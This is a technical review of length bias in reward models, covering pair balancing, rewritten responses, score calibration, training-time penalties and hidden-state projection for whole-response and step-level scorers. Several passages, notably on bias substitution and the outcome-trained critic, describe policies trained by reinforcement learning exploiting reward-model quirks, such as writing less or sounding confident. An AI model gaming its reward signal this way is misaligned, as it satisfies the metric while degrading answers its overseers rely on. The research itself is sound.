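A reward model can learn to score by length from the length gaps between candidates in its training pairs, so one remedy is to change the pairs. Developers can drop pairs until the gaps cancel out, match the lengths of the two candidates in each pair, add pairs with the opposite gap, or rewrite candidates so that only the length or only the content changes.

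### What each procedure does to the length weight

Each pair pushes on b, the weight on length, in proportion to its length gap and to the probability the model gives to the wrong order. Dropping pairs until the average gap is zero removes the initial push and can also correct a model that already favors length. For example, if gaps of +1 and −1 are equally common and b is ln 4, the pairs with a shorter chosen candidate push b down four times as hard as the other pairs push it up.

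But b can move away from zero again once the model learns to judge quality. Suppose detailed correct steps are easier to recognize, so that based on quality alone, the model gives the right order a probability of 90% when the chosen step is longer and only 60% when it is shorter. The pairs with shorter chosen steps then push b down four times as hard as the other pairs push it up. If the quality term stays fixed, b settles at about −0.9, so the model favors shorter steps even though the pairs are balanced by length.

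Matching the lengths within each pair makes every length gap zero, so no pair changes b. This keeps the model from learning a length preference but doesn't remove one it already has. *Dr. SoW* (2024) sampled 32 responses per prompt, used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response, and applied a length threshold before picking the rejected one at random. A threshold limits the gap without making it zero. If the chosen response is always three tokens longer, b still rises, but more slowly.

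Adding pairs in which the chosen candidate is shorter can balance the lengths without discarding any data. If the chosen candidate is longer in 80 of 100 pairs, adding 60 such pairs with gaps of the same size restores the balance. Singhal and colleagues did something similar, though they weren't targeting length. They added pairs in which a rejected answer was marked as better than the chosen answer to a different question. If chosen answers are longer on average in the original data, rejected answers are longer by the same average amount in the new pairs.

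Training on pairs in which one answer was written for a different question reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. Part of the length preference probably survived because an answer to a different question is easy to spot. The model soon ranks such pairs confidently, and after that they barely change b.

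Rewriting can produce two versions with the same content and different lengths, which developers can label as a tie. If the loss treats each order as equally likely, its slope is

d(loss)/db = g × [σ(bg) − ½].

This slope is zero only at b = 0 and otherwise moves b back toward zero, whatever the other pairs contain. Rewrites that change the content but not the length don't move b, but they train the model to score quality when the steps are equally long.

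### A cue that survives balancing

A zero average gap can hide opposite gaps in different types of problem. Here are eight invented pairs of steps:

| Problem type | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| Arithmetic | 20 | 14 | +6 |
| Arithmetic | 22 | 18 | +4 |
| Arithmetic | 13 | 15 | −2 |
| Geometry | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| Geometry | 25 | 31 | −6 |
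| Geometry | 21 | 25 | −4 |
| Geometry | 30 | 28 | +2 |

The length gaps add up to zero, and the chosen step is longer in half of the pairs. Yet a model that prefers long steps in arithmetic and short steps in geometry still ranks six of the eight pairs correctly, using only topic and length.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* tuned a length penalty until the average length gap in its new pairs was as close to zero as possible. These eight pairs would pass that check. They would also pass the stricter check used by Singhal and colleagues, which groups the gaps into 10-token bins and requires positive and negative gaps of each size to be equally common.

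Developers can balance within each problem type instead, but a network may also distinguish pairs by difficulty, position in the solution or which model wrote them. Ten problem types, five positions and five gap sizes make 250 groups. Dividing the 26,000 step pairs from PRM800K among them would leave about 100 pairs per group, before any balancing. Matched pairs avoid this problem because each pair is balanced by itself. Adding a mirror image of every pair, with the same right and wrong content but the lengths swapped, also avoids it.

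### Training on rewritten responses

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026, AAAI), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, trained whole-response reward models on rewrites. They started with 50,000 general preference pairs in which the preferred response was longer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 474,000 versions that changed the length but kept the content, for example by adding filler sentences, and about 471,000 that changed the content but kept the length, for example by replacing facts.

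Researchers looked for length bias in pairs where a reward model preferred the longer response, A, to the shorter one, B. They rewrote A to match B's length, or B to match A's, and scored the pair again. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the preference, which happened in 47.4% of pairs.

They turned the biased pairs into two kinds of training pair. In the first, they paired the shortened A with the original B and marked B as better. In the second, they paired an original response with a version of the same length but altered content, and marked the original as better. This produced about 412,000 pairs in total.

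These labels have several weaknesses. The label that B is better comes from the reward model being corrected, and it overrides the original label. In both kinds of pair, the original text is labeled better than the rewrite, so a model could learn to recognize GPT-4o-mini's style. Agrawal and colleagues avoided artificially altered steps because alterations can leave superficial traces that a model may exploit. Altered content also isn't always worse. One example in the extended version of *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) adds the names of two hit songs to a reply about a singer's albums, which many readers would consider an improvement.

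Kim and colleagues also match lengths only loosely. They sort responses into five length ranges and treat those in the same range as equally long, but the top range runs from 377 to 5,220 tokens.

The first column of results below covers Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a response that was shorter than the other by at least two length ranges. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare chatbots. The other columns are parts of RewardBench. ODIN is an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

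| Reward model | Shorter response better | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 24.9% | 71.8% | 48.5% | 33.4% | 42.0% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.9% | 48.7% | 51.4% | 48.5% |
| Uncorrected model, all weights retrained | 49.3% | 49.1% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Uncorrected model, small added layers trained | 24.8% | 73.2% | 49.6% | 33.2% | 42.7% |
| New model trained on the rewrites | 50.8% | 46.6% | 49.3% | 50.4% | 48.2% |

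The uncorrected model's accuracy was 24.9% on pairs whose worse response is longer, a clear reversal. Retraining all its weights raised that accuracy only to chance. The retrained model is also close to 50% in the other four columns, including ordinary chat, where the uncorrected model scored 71.8%. Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance, but one would also expect it if retraining had erased most of what the model had learned.

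The erasure was not complete. On the factual questions of RewardBench 2, where the model picks the best of four answers and chance is 25%, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 46.1%. Over the five categories tested, however, the average fell from 29.3% to 27.6%. (The paper prints 25.0% as the uncorrected model's average, but its five results average 29.3%.)

Training only small added layers left the length preference unchanged. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial retraining. The result also fits the calculation above, since pairs of matched length don't change b.

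The results in reinforcement learning are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues used the reward models to train a small language model and compared its answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat. Its win rate was 28.5% with the uncorrected reward model, and 30.7% and 32.6% with the two reward models fully trained on rewrites, although its answers were only about half as long. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 19.0%, 36.1% and 37.2%. A reward model can evidently rank one language model's answers usefully even when it does poorly on general benchmarks.

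### Rewrites as a test

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the loss and used rewrites only to test the result. They had a language model lengthen a good answer, then shorten the lengthened version, and compared the two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues recommend. A third version was long and drifted off topic.

| Reward model | Same content, long against short | On topic against off topic |
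|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 billion parameters | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| New loss, 2 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary, 9 billion parameters | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| New loss, 9 billion parameters | 48.0% | 64.2% |

The paper doesn't state which version counts as correct in the first comparison. If it is the short version, the ordinary larger model preferred the long one about 75% of the time. Either way, both versions have the same content, so the ideal result is close to 50%, and the new loss comes close to that.

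In the second comparison, the ordinary smaller model preferred the off-topic version about 60% of the time. In the printed example, the off-topic text is about 40% longer than the on-topic text, so length may have contributed to this preference, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues reproduced RRM, a method that adds artificial pairs, including ties, to weaken unwanted cues. With the larger model, RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section from 82.9% to 91.4% but lowered accuracy on its safety section from 89.7% to 81.0%. Adding pairs can therefore reduce accuracy on some tasks, even though it keeps all the original pairs.

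### The cost of balancing

Dropping pairs to balance the lengths discards much of the data when the imbalance is large. If the chosen candidate is longer in a share p of the pairs, at most a fraction 2(1 − p) of the pairs can remain. That is 89% for WebGPT, where p is 55.7%, but only 40% when p is 80%. If the 26,000 step pairs from PRM800K were that unbalanced, at most 10,400 would remain.

Balancing can also remove a preference that people really have. Bu and colleagues argue that some questions call for long answers and others for short ones, so a model that ignores length everywhere will misjudge what people want. They compared several reward models on WebGPT:

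| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

Balancing lowered overall accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and raised the failure rate on pairs with a longer chosen answer from 19.5% to 44.3%. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they sorted them only by which answer was longer. Some of the longer answers may have been chosen because they were more accurate, not because the question needed a long answer.

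Part of the accuracy lost by balancing the training pairs had come from the length cue. If pairs where the better answer is longer counted the same as pairs where it is shorter, the ordinary model would score 58.2% and the balanced model 59.2%. The ordinary model's rankings would also reverse on any test where the better answer is longer in fewer than about 32% of pairs. The balanced model scores above 50% on both kinds of pair, so its rankings would not reverse on any mix of them.

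The adaptive method, adaptive length-bias mitigation (ALBM), doesn't change the pairs. It gives the reward model one output for quality, one for length, and a third that reads only the question and decides how much length should count:

score = quality + weight(question) × length reward.

ALBM is also above 50% on both kinds of pair, and it has the highest overall accuracy here. But with two other base models, it scored lower than the ordinary model, at 63.3% against 64.5% and 62.9% against 63.3%.

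Bu and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Its answers averaged 198 tokens before this training, 261 after training with the ordinary reward model and 125 after training with the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the balanced version's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary version's in 45%. Singhal and colleagues found that balancing also made answers on Stack shorter than before training, but there the balanced version won 57% of comparisons, so whether shorter answers are better depends on the data.

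There is less reason for a step-level model to adapt to length if it scores correctness. Fein and colleagues aim to keep length from changing the score when correctness stays the same, which is a suitable goal for mathematics. A length weight that varies with the question could violate this goal, because the model could learn to score long steps higher in arithmetic and short ones higher in geometry, as in the eight pairs above.

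### Applying the procedures to steps

Training pairs need separate controls for the length of the latest step and the length of the whole prefix, including that step, because pairs with the same earlier text determine only the sum of the weights on these two lengths. Balancing the pairs could bring that sum to zero with a weight of +0.1 on step length and −0.1 on prefix length. The model would then look unbiased on pairs with the same earlier text but still penalize long prefixes in other comparisons.

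Different kinds of pair solve different parts of this problem:

| Pair | Step gap | Prefix gap | Weight that the pair can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared earlier text, steps of different length | 14 | 14 | Only the sum |
| Different earlier text, latest steps of equal length | 0 | 14 | Prefix length |
| Different earlier text, prefixes of equal length | 14 | 0 | Step length |

In each row, the chosen candidate should be the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half.

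Developers have to control the number of steps separately. Within one solution, a wrong prefix is always longer than a correct one, so they have to combine solutions to the same problem that go wrong at different points. Suppose one solution goes wrong at step 2 and another at step 6. The second solution's first five steps are correct, so they can be the chosen candidate against the first solution's two-step wrong prefix, which is three steps shorter. The second solution's first three steps can also be the chosen candidate against its own six-step wrong prefix, which is three steps longer. If both kinds of pair appear equally often, the number of steps doesn't predict which candidate is chosen.

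The position of the error should also vary. Agrawal and colleagues use later steps as rejected candidates. Developers could offset these by adding repeats of earlier steps, which are also bad next steps because the solution has already taken them.

Most of these measures are inferences from whole-response models:

| Change to the pairs | Whole-response models | Step-level models |
|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs to balance length | Singhal and colleagues; Bu and colleagues | Inference |
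| Share the earlier text | Not applicable | Agrawal and colleagues; He and colleagues |
| Match the tokens in the latest step | Kim and colleagues, approximately | Inference |
| Add pairs with the opposite gap | Singhal and colleagues, indirectly | Inference |
| Train on rewrites | Kim and colleagues | Inference; Zheng and colleagues lengthened steps only for testing |
| Vary the error's position to remove a length cue | Not applicable | Inference |
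| Pair prefixes with different numbers of steps | Not applicable | Inference |

Rewriting may be easier for mathematical steps than for general answers, because changing a number makes a step wrong without changing its style. Suppose developers have a short and a long version of Maya's third step, each with the right total and with the wrong one. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives four pairs, which differ in length by +14, −14, 0 and 0 words. These differences cancel within a single prefix, so they also cancel within every problem type and at every position. The same language model can write all four versions, which removes authorship as a cue.

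## Removing length from the loss or from the score

Developers who can't change the training pairs can instead subtract the effect of length from the finished scores, or add a term to the training loss that discourages the model from using length. Either way, they have to estimate how much of a score is due to length, and most methods estimate this from how scores vary with length.

### Subtracting the length trend

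The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for every token or character. The penalty has to be tuned to the model's score scale. Huang and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.001 per character had no effect on a reward model whose scores range from about −1,000 to 1,000.

Their post-hoc calibration estimates the correction from the scores themselves. It assumes that

score = quality + bias(length),

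and that quality is unrelated to length. The average score of answers of a given length then shows the bias at that length, apart from a constant, so the correction is

corrected score = score − expected score at that length.

To find the expected score at length L, Huang and colleagues use LOWESS, a standard method for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points. It takes a fixed share of the answers, those closest to L in length, and gives each a weight of

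(1 − (d/D)³)³,

where d is the answer's distance from L and D is the distance of the farthest answer in the group. It fits a straight line to the weighted points and reads off the line's value at L. It then refits the curve three times, each time giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from it. The method needs no labels and no training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

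### Five scored answers

With only five answers, a single straight line can stand in for the curve. Suppose a model that favors long answers gives these scores:

| Answer | Words | Correct | Score | Trend | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Yes | 1.4 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | 200 | No | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| C | 300 | Yes | 2.4 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| D | 400 | No | 1.9 | 2.5 | −0.6 |
| E | 500 | Yes | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 |

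The best-fitting line rises by 0.5 per 100 words. Before the correction, the wrong answer D outranks the correct answer A. Afterwards, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The method works here because the correct and wrong answers have the same average length.

Now take a model with no length bias, which gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, and let the two longest answers be the wrong ones:

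| Answer | Words | Correct | Score | Trend | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Yes | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 200 | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| C | 300 | Yes | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| D | 400 | No | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| E | 500 | No | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The scores fall with length only because the long answers are wrong. Subtracting that trend penalizes short answers for being correct, so the ranking, which was perfect before the correction, now places E above A.

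### Results across 33 reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models trained on preference pairs, using RewardBench. These are the changes in the benchmark score, in percentage points:

| Correction | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | +2.18 | +5.97 | −1.76 |
| Calibration | +2.93 | +9.01 | −1.03 |
| Fixed penalty, then calibration | +3.11 | +9.22 | −1.02 |

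The headline gain of 3.11 points therefore comes from the combination. Calibration alone reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02.

Some of the gain on RewardBench arises because its better answers are often shorter. Always picking the shorter answer scores 60% overall and 90% on the hard chat section, so a correction that shifts models toward short answers will tend to help there. Huang and colleagues tried multiplying the subtracted length trend by different constants. A constant of 1 brings the correlation between score and length to about zero, but 1.4 gave the largest average gain, 3.14 points. At 1.4 the corrected scores favor short answers, which would lower accuracy on a test where the better answers are longer.

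The gains were smaller for 46 models whose scores are implicit rewards. The average gain was about 1.6 points, and the largest loss was 3.7. A cruder version of the method, which subtracts the plain average score of answers of similar length, cut one model's result from 71.5 to 49.9.

The corrected scores also worked better for training. Huang and colleagues had a reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those pairs with DPO. They measured its length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a judge would prefer its answers to another model's if both were the same length. The win rate was 41.8% with the original scores and 51.4% with calibration. A fixed penalty, the simplest correction, achieved most of that improvement, with a win rate of 50.0%.

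### Fitting a curve during training

Zhao and colleagues move the correction into training with FiMi-RM, which has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and let it acquire a length bias. Next they train a small second network that sees only the length of an answer and outputs a number, curve(length). Its loss is

−|ρ(score, curve(length))|,

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, so the network learns whatever curve best follows the scores. In the last stage they train the reward model further with

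Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(score, curve(length))|,

which pushes its scores away from the curve. The two networks take turns every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the scores change.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be wrong either below that length or above it.

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy separately for test pairs whose chosen answer is longer and for those whose rejected answer is longer. The last column is the plain average of the two:

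| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, fixed penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
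| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.7% |

The ordinary Gemma model scored below chance when the rejected answer was longer, and FiMi-RM raised its accuracy on those pairs by almost 19 points. With both groups weighted equally, its average accuracy rose by 3.5 points. The Qwen model's average rose by less than one point, so FiMi-RM mostly moved its errors from one group to the other. The accuracy on all pairs doesn't show either effect clearly, because the chosen answer is longer in 58% of them.

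Picking the best of eight answers with the corrected models instead of the ordinary ones raised the length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma.

Like the one in *CoLD*, this correlation term penalizes a link between score and length even when quality explains it. The correlation is also computed across many prompts, so a model could lower it by giving lower scores to every answer on prompts that call for long answers, without changing how it ranks two answers to the same prompt. The accuracies above show that FiMi-RM did change those rankings, but a low correlation alone would not prove that.

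### Penalizing information about length

A correlation can miss a dependence that isn't a straight line. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use mutual information instead, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their method, DIR, aims to maximize

I(preference; content) − λ × I(preference; length),

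where I is mutual information, "preference" is the reward model's verdict on a pair, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Neither term is practical to compute exactly. The Bradley-Terry loss stands in for the first. For the second, DIR trains a small classifier on the reward model's internal representations of the two answers, taking the chosen one's minus the rejected one's. The classifier guesses whether the chosen answer is the longer of the two. The penalty for a pair is

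log q(true label) − average of log q(label) over all the labels in the batch,

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to a label. If the representations reveal nothing about relative length, the classifier does no better on the true label than on one borrowed from another pair, and the average penalty is about zero. In each round, the classifier first learns to guess better, and the reward model then learns to make guessing harder. (The printed loss has the opposite sign, which would reward the information, but the text makes the intention clear.)

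The penalty weakens as the training pairs become more unbalanced. Suppose the classifier always gives 90% to the true label, and the chosen answer is longer in a share p of the pairs. The average penalty is then 2p(1 − p) × ln 9:

| Chosen answer is longer | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 1.10 |
| 80% | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 |

If the chosen answer is always longer, every label in the batch is the same, so the penalty disappears when the length shortcut is strongest. DIR would need some pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter to have any effect.

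Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a preference dataset whose chosen examples were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707). The scores of an ordinary model trained on these pairs still correlated with length at 0.533 on *RM-Bench*. DIR reduced the correlation to 0.468, which was the lowest among the methods they compared but still substantial.

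They take the first figure as a sign that the pairwise loss itself tends to produce a "longer is better" rule. But the loss treats longer and shorter answers alike, and the average length gap in these pairs should at first push the length weight down. A positive correlation could come from a preference for formatting, differences between prompts, or tendencies inherited from the base model.

The results after reinforcement learning are stronger. A Llama 3.1 model trained with DIR's scores averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, against 63.9% with the next-best reward model, ALBM, and its answers were shorter (679 tokens against 722). On *ProcessBench*, the benchmark closest to judging steps, it scored 27.7%, below the 29.5% with an uncorrected public reward model. With a weaker starting model, DIR gave the higher score, 13.8% against 10.3%.

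### When the model already penalizes length

These methods mainly target a preference for long answers, but the four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested already penalize wordiness in correct mathematical answers. A further length penalty makes such a model worse. Suppose a correct answer beats a wrong one by 1.0 on quality but is 300 words longer, and the model subtracts 0.002 per word. The correct answer still wins by 0.4, but it loses by 0.2 if a developer subtracts another 0.002 per word. In a similar case from Huang and colleagues' own plots, one reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length (−0.04), and the fixed penalty changed that to −0.30.

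Checking the trend between score and length first doesn't always reveal the sign of the length bias. Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the four models that penalize wordy correct answers in mathematics, yet its scores correlate positively with length, at 0.27, on the general benchmark RewardBench 2. Calibration based on that trend would lower the scores of long answers, including the long mathematical answers that the model already scores too low.

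Fein and colleagues' repair works inside the model. A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and its last layer turns h into a score. They record h for a short and a wordy correct answer to each of many problems, subtract the average for the short ones from the average for the wordy ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for wordiness. For every new text they remove the part of h that lies along p:

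new h = h − (p·h) p.

If the last layer is linear with weights w, the score changes by

−(p·h) × (w·p).

The factor w·p is positive if the model rewards wordiness and negative if it penalizes it. Suppose p·h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. If w·p is 0.5, the correction subtracts 1.5 points from the long answer and 0.5 from the short one, which removes the long answer's advantage from length. If w·p is −0.5, it adds those amounts instead, and the long answer recovers the points it had lost for length. The same procedure corrects either bias, so nobody has to know the sign beforehand.

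In tests, the length correction reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model, which favors long answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. When the five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to grade-school problems, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The repair has limits, several of which Fein and colleagues report. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Their statistical test rules out a loss of five points, but that margin is about as large as the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The direction built from mathematics was not a safe substitute for correcting choices on general prompts, so they had to build new directions from general prompts. Some models also encode a bias along several directions, so removing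 one leaves part of the bias in place.

A language model wrote the wordy answers, so p may also contain that model's rewriting style. If thorough answers lie in the same direction as padded ones, removing that direction also discards information about quality. Fein and colleagues had this problem with flattery. They could not make the reward models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right.

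### Trends across prompts and within them

A reward model compares answers to the same prompt, but calibration fits one trend of score against length to the answers from all prompts. That trend can differ from the trend within a single prompt. If code questions have long answers and low scores, and trivia questions have short answers and high scores, scores fall with length overall even if the model gives the longer answer a higher score on every question.

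*Reward Bias Substitution* tested how much this matters by using Huang and colleagues' calibration with five reward models to choose among several answers to the same prompt. On general prompts, the average size of the overall correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, all four recent models ended up favoring short answers, three of them with a stronger length preference than before. On grade-school mathematics, all five models ended up favoring long answers, and the four recent ones did so more strongly than before. One model's choices in mathematics became 3.6 points less accurate.

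Fein and colleagues' repair did better on this test, reducing the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts and from 0.08 to 0.01 in mathematics.

### Bias substitution

A correction that works on existing answers can still fail once a language model trains against the corrected scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes one such failure, which it calls reward bias substitution: removing one bias leads training to exploit another that is correlated with it.

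The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran each of three penalties four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty and those with the strongest one:

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average response, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
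| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor the tendency to give in to users changed by a statistically significant amount. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the decline.

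The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" because they add words, and that training moves toward confidence because the reward model already prefers confident answers. This explanation is open to doubt because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and the model may have answered worse simply because it wrote less. An overly strong penalty could have produced much the same results without any other bias taking over. The experiment also added the penalty to a reward model that already penalizes wordiness in mathematics. A run that rewards hedging while keeping the length penalty would help separate the explanations.

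A proof in the same paper shows why ordinary tests can't predict the outcome. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. If the language model's answers follow a bell curve in all three, removing length from the reward changes the result of training by

change in average quality = −cov(length, quality)/β,

change in average confidence = −cov(length, confidence)/β,

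where β is the strength with which training holds the model to its starting point, and the covariances come from the starting model's own answers. If longer answers tend to be better, with a covariance of 0.5, the correction lowers quality by 0.5/β. If they tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5, it raises quality by the same amount. The reward model, the correction and the test set are identical in the two cases, so no result on that test set can tell them apart, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

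They can be distinguished by training with the corrected scores, or using those scores to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring quality and the other suspected biases in the output. In a survey of 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning, none reported all of this.

### Corrections for step scores

Subtracting a trend is riskier for step-level models, because even a perfect model's scores fall over the course of a solution that contains an error. Maya's four prefixes scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.06 and 0.04. The best straight line through them falls by 0.37 per step, and subtracting it leaves −0.09, +0.27, −0.27 and +0.09. The complete wrong solution now outranks the correct first step. A trend fitted to thousands of solutions would be smoother, but errors would still cause the decline. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, this kind of calibration made choices based on step scores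 less accurate, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

The remedy is to estimate the trend separately among right and wrong answers. In the second set of five answers, scores don't change with length within either group, so there would be no trend to subtract. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model trained on final outcomes instead of preference pairs, which scores every prefix of a solution by its chance of ending in the right answer. Among complete or cut-off responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones got lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43. When the raw scores were used as a reward, the language model learned to exploit this and stopped reasoning.

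They then took 512 responses with known outcomes, divided them into ten groups by length, and measured how the score changed from group to group among responses with the same outcome. The reward became

1 if score − offset(length) > 0.52, and 0 otherwise.

The corrected score with a cut-off agreed with the true outcome for 93.4% of the 512 responses. The cut-off matters as much as the correction. Training directly on the corrected score still pushed length up or down, depending on the strength of the correction. With the cut-off, changing the length of a solution that already passes doesn't raise its reward. Training on this reward matched training on true outcomes.

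The same procedure could work for a step-level model trained on pairs, with two additions. First, when the steps in each pair share a prefix, training doesn't determine the zero point of the scores, which can differ from one prefix to another. Developers would need some labeled steps to fix it before a single cut-off could suit every prefix. Second, the offsets should depend separately on the length of the latest step and the length of the whole prefix.

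Length corrections may also have to depend on the kind of step. In *LUCID*, the judge's bias against long steps was strongest for calculations and weakest for steps that set up the problem. Using one curve for all steps would correct calculations too little and setup steps too much.

A trend also can't be carried over to lengths it was not fitted on. If a bias adds 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, roughly the shape Zhao and colleagues found, a line fitted to short steps would subtract 4.0 from a 400-token prefix whose true bias is 1.0. The model would then strongly favor short prefixes. Anyone who moves from grade-school problems to olympiad problems, or from single steps to whole solutions, has to fit the correction again.

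Of the corrections tested here, only Zhao and colleagues' has results that give accuracy separately for pairs whose worse step is longer and pairs whose worse step is shorter, and no correction should be adopted without both figures. The earlier example model had accuracies of 35% on the first kind and 90% on the second, so it scored 40.5% on a test where the worse step was longer in 90% of pairs. A correction twice as strong as it should be could swap the two accuracies, which would raise the score on that test to 84.5% but leave the average over the two kinds of pair at 62.5%.
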